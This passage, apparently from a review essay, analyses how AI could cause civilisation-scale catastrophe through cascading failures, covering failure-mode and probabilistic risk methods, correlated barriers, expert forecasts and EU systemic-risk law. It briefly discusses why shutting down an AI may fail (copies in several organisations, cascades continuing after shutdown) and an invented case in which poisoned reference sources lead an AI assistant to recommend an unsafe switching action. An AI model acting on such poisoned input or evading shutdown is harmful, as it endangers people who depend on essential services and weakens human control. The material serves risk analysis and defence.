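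This view has some historical support. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. They also stress that even a terrible disaster would be far from extinction. People live in scattered places and very different circumstances, and some could adapt after a financial collapse, a regional war or the loss of worldwide communications. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why all of these scattered groups would die out.

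Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more interconnected than any past civilisation, and cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a crisis that spread from one region to the whole world. This answers the claim that a collapse would stay local, but not the claim that people would recover, because governments and supply chains kept working through the pandemic, though under great strain. A stronger reply is that collapsed societies in the past often had intact neighbours who could trade with them or take in refugees, and a worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbours.

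Slow adoption is also less reassuring for some risks than others. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI is still exposed to attackers who adopt it at once. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, expects financial firms to have less time to fix security flaws before anyone exploits them (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026). Microsoft's president gave a similar warning after the November outages. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first, but they still have to test and install each fix.

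The accumulative hypothesis is about slow change, so a slow spread of AI doesn't refute it. Slow change gives institutions time to respond, but each step may seem too small to justify a response. Humanity's survival of every past disaster is also weak evidence against a future catastrophe, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

### Naming each step

Sienicki and Sienicki adapt failure-mode analysis, in which engineers examine how a system can fail and what each failure would lead to. Their version, which assigns no scores or probabilities, requires anyone who claims that a single AI action could set off a large-scale failure to identify the action, how the damage would spread, and which barriers would have to fail. Anyone who claims the result would be an existential catastrophe must also explain why the loss would be permanent. They count three kinds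 of permanent loss: extinction, a collapse that survivors can never reverse, and a state in which people live on but have lost any real influence over their future.

Each step in an argument needs its own evidence. Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks, for example, supports the claim that a failure can spread between a power grid and a communications network, but it provides no evidence about whether people could rebuild both. An argument can therefore have good support for its first three steps and almost none for the fourth.

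Kasirzadeh's scenario meets part of this standard. She names an initiating action (the cyberattack) and a plausible path from blackouts to failing markets and unrest. She says much less about the barriers. Hospitals have emergency generators, grid operators rehearse restarting a dead network, and central banks can lend to banks that run short of cash. The scenario would be more convincing if she explained why such measures fail on three continents at once.

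#### Why switching off the AI may not help

Switching off the AI is the obvious barrier to a cascade. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this often works, especially for one model on known computers, but identify several ways it can fail. One bad action can start failures that continue through existing links after the AI is off. Several copies may be running in different organisations. An operator may also hesitate because a hospital or a payment system depends on the AI and has no substitute. Shutdown therefore works best if organisations keep alternatives ready and practise using them.

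#### Separating catastrophe from permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent. In their notation, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, E is a permanent loss of one of the three kinds, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers cases with no sudden disaster, such as people gradually handing so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

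The formula can prevent a mistake, even though it supplies no numbers. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and the loss is permanent in ten of them. A new safeguard prevents 50 of the recoverable catastrophes and two of the permanent ones, so 48 catastrophes remain and the number with a permanent loss falls from ten to eight. But the share of catastrophes that end in permanent loss rises from 10% to 17%, so an analyst who looked only at that share would wrongly think the safeguard had made things worse.

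### Putting numbers on chains of failure

Engineers in the nuclear industry estimate such chances with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what might happen next, and estimate the probability of each branch. The result shows which sequences contribute most to the risk of a damaged reactor core, and therefore where an extra safeguard would reduce that risk the most.

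*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method for general-purpose AI. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, then trace how these could lead to harm in society. They estimate how likely and severe each harm is, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

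Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the risk of failure is harder to estimate for AI than for a power station. An engineer can divide a power station into generators, transformers and breakers, and combine their known failure rates. Nobody can divide a neural network in this way. The system may also change when its developer updates it, or fail in a way no assessor thought of. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

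Asking assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, is more honest than asking for exact probabilities, but the uncertainty grows with the length of the chain. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and assessors put the chance of each, given the steps before it, between 3% and 30%. The chance of the whole chain then lies between about 1 in 1.2 million and 1 in 120. Reaching either extreme requires all four estimates to err in the same direction, which can easily happen if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. Even so, assessors can see which step contributes most to the uncertainty and study that one first.

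#### Barriers that fail together

The most dangerous mistake in such calculations is to treat barriers as independent when they are not. Suppose five barriers stand between an AI error and a disaster, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. But if a shared cause, such as reliance on the same AI model or network, disables all five 1% of the time, they fail together in about 1 in 100 cases, or about 1,000 times as often.

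| Barriers | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Five independent barriers, each failing 10% of the time | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same five, with a shared cause that disables them all 1% of the time | About 1 in 100 |
| The same, after halving the rate at which each barrier fails by itself | About 1 in 100 |
| The same, after adding a sixth barrier that the shared cause also disables | About 1 in 100 |
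| The same, after adding a sixth barrier that the shared cause can't affect | About 1 in 1,000 |

As with the backup pumps described earlier, adding more barriers of the same kind hardly reduces the risk, while adding one that works differently reduces it tenfold. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still fail about 10% of the time. Engineers would have to test them together, and would need about 300 tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1%, and about 300,000 to be as confident that it is below 1 in 100,000.

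A shared cause can also make several things worse at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates a group of AI agents that serve a company's customers and can all encounter the same hostile trigger. In the simulation, the trigger raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%. A measure of how recoverable the damage is also falls from 0.85 to 0.25, and each failure does 2.5 times as much damage.

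Suppose the recoverability measure is the share of a loss that the company gets back. The expected unrecovered loss per step is then more than 560 times as large after the trigger as before it. If the trigger is active 1% of the time, an analyst who averaged each of the three quantities separately and multiplied the averages would underestimate the long-run loss by a factor of more than four. The simulation uses illustrative figures, so these results don't describe any real group of agents, but they show how correct estimates of every factor can still lead to a wrong estimate of the risk.

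#### Analysis without probabilities

Some safety researchers prefer to avoid probabilities altogether. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, notes that Leveson developed her control-based approach to accidents partly because accurate probabilities are hard to obtain. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turns the hazard analysis that grew out of her approach into a guideline for AI systems that accounts for their opacity and unpredictable capabilities.

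This approach suits cascades because it focuses on the connections between parts. But it doesn't show a regulator with a limited budget which of 50 hazards to deal with first. *Unsafe at any AUC* also treats the approach's usefulness for AI as an open question, and warns that a more detailed analysis may make it easier for people to mistake a system that passes for a safe one. Probabilistic assessments have a similar problem because a precise number can look more reliable than the guesses behind it. An organisation could sensibly use the control-based method to find hazards and rough probabilities to rank them.

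### What experts expect

Surveys have asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, but seldom how it would happen. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, 169 people made forecasts, gave reasons and tried to persuade one another over several months. They included specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

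The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave about 2.1% and 0.38%. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

These figures bear on the claim that collapse is not extinction. Dividing each group's second figure by its first suggests that the specialists saw about a 25% chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 18%. These estimates are rough, because the ratio of two medians may not match anyone's opinion. But they suggest that both groups expected most catastrophes to leave survivors, and that they disagreed far more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would end in extinction. The forecasts were made before the release of ChatGPT,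 and participants might answer differently now.

A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), shows how much the wording matters. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In one group, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. In another group, whose question named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%. But an outcome can't be more likely from one particular cause than from any cause. Differences between the groups might explain some of the gap, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Detailed stories about cascades could have the same effect on readers.

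Neither survey separated sudden takeovers from accumulating harms, so a high average doesn't support the accumulative case in particular. Interviews can explore mechanisms in more depth, but they cover far fewer people. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, interviewed six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. They used the interviews to illustrate how environmental harm from AI might spread between sectors, and stated that the answers are not primary evidence.

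Experts would probably give more useful answers about single steps within their own field. Grid engineers could estimate how long it would take to restore power after attacks on several countries at once, and public health specialists could estimate how many people would die in the meantime. Both groups could check their judgement against smaller versions of these events that they have seen, whereas AI researchers have no comparable experience of civilisations collapsing.

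### How little research covers the spread of failures

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on how advanced AI affects the security of essential services such as energy, water and health care. Of the 226 sources they kept, 157 dealt with new abilities that AI gives attackers or defenders, while only 23 dealt with failures spreading from one system to another. They call the evidence on these cascades "comparatively sparse" and say this is because cascades are hard to observe.

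The counts show what researchers have studied, which may not be what is most dangerous. The reviewers may also have missed some relevant work, because their listed search terms include "attack", "defense" and "supply chain" but no word for a cascade.

Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented case. An electricity company uses an AI assistant that looks up manuals and incident reports, and an attacker alters one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Neighbouring parts of the system come under more stress, and other software reuses the same false information. This example partly meets Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, since it includes the first action, two means of spread and a human check that fails. The result could be a brief local fault or a large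 blackout, depending on how heavily loaded the grid was and what its protective equipment did, which the example doesn't specify.

Safety work generally concentrates on single models. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how the parts of an AI system fit together, cites a count in which more than 57% of responsible AI measures applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. The experiments on groups of AI agents have begun to fill this gap, but only with a handful of agents each. Studies of real dependencies between AI and essential services, which Kolt and colleagues also called for, would do more to settle the argument than further scenarios.

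### Systemic risk in European law

European law already uses the term "systemic risk", but its meaning has changed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) traces the term's entry into policy to the Lamfalussy Report, a 1990 report on banking. The EU regulation that set up the ESRB in 2010 defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. This definition concerns the whole system and does not limit what the trigger can be.

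The EU's AI Act of 2024 ties systemic risk to particular models, defining it as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their harm to health, safety, rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model's developer to the companies that build products on it and the people who use those products. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

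This definition fits a common-cause failure well, such as a defect in one powerful model used in thousands of products, but it fits some cascades poorly. If many modest models cause a crash by reacting to one another, as automated traders did in 2010, the danger comes from their interaction, and there may be no single model with high-impact capabilities.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer to the idea of a small trigger with large effects. It lists features that can contribute to a systemic risk, including harm that compounds or cascades, harm that happens too fast for countermeasures, and harm that is hard to reverse. Another is asymmetric impact, in which a few actors or events cause damage out of proportion to their number. Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful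 manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That list has no separate item for failures that spread between many companies' systems, so a developer would have to identify them itself, often without knowing what its customers have connected to the model.

Financial regulators have tools that don't depend on knowing in advance which AI model is dangerous. In ESRB (2025), the ESRB's scientific committee proposed that regulators respond to AI by adjusting the capital and cash reserves that financial firms must hold and by strengthening circuit breakers. Reserves help a bank absorb a loss whether a person, a simple program or an advanced AI caused it. No equivalent EU-wide rule requires hospitals or water companies to keep a set number of staff who can work without AI. Before setting one, regulators would need to find out how much of the work in these organisations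 already depends on AI.
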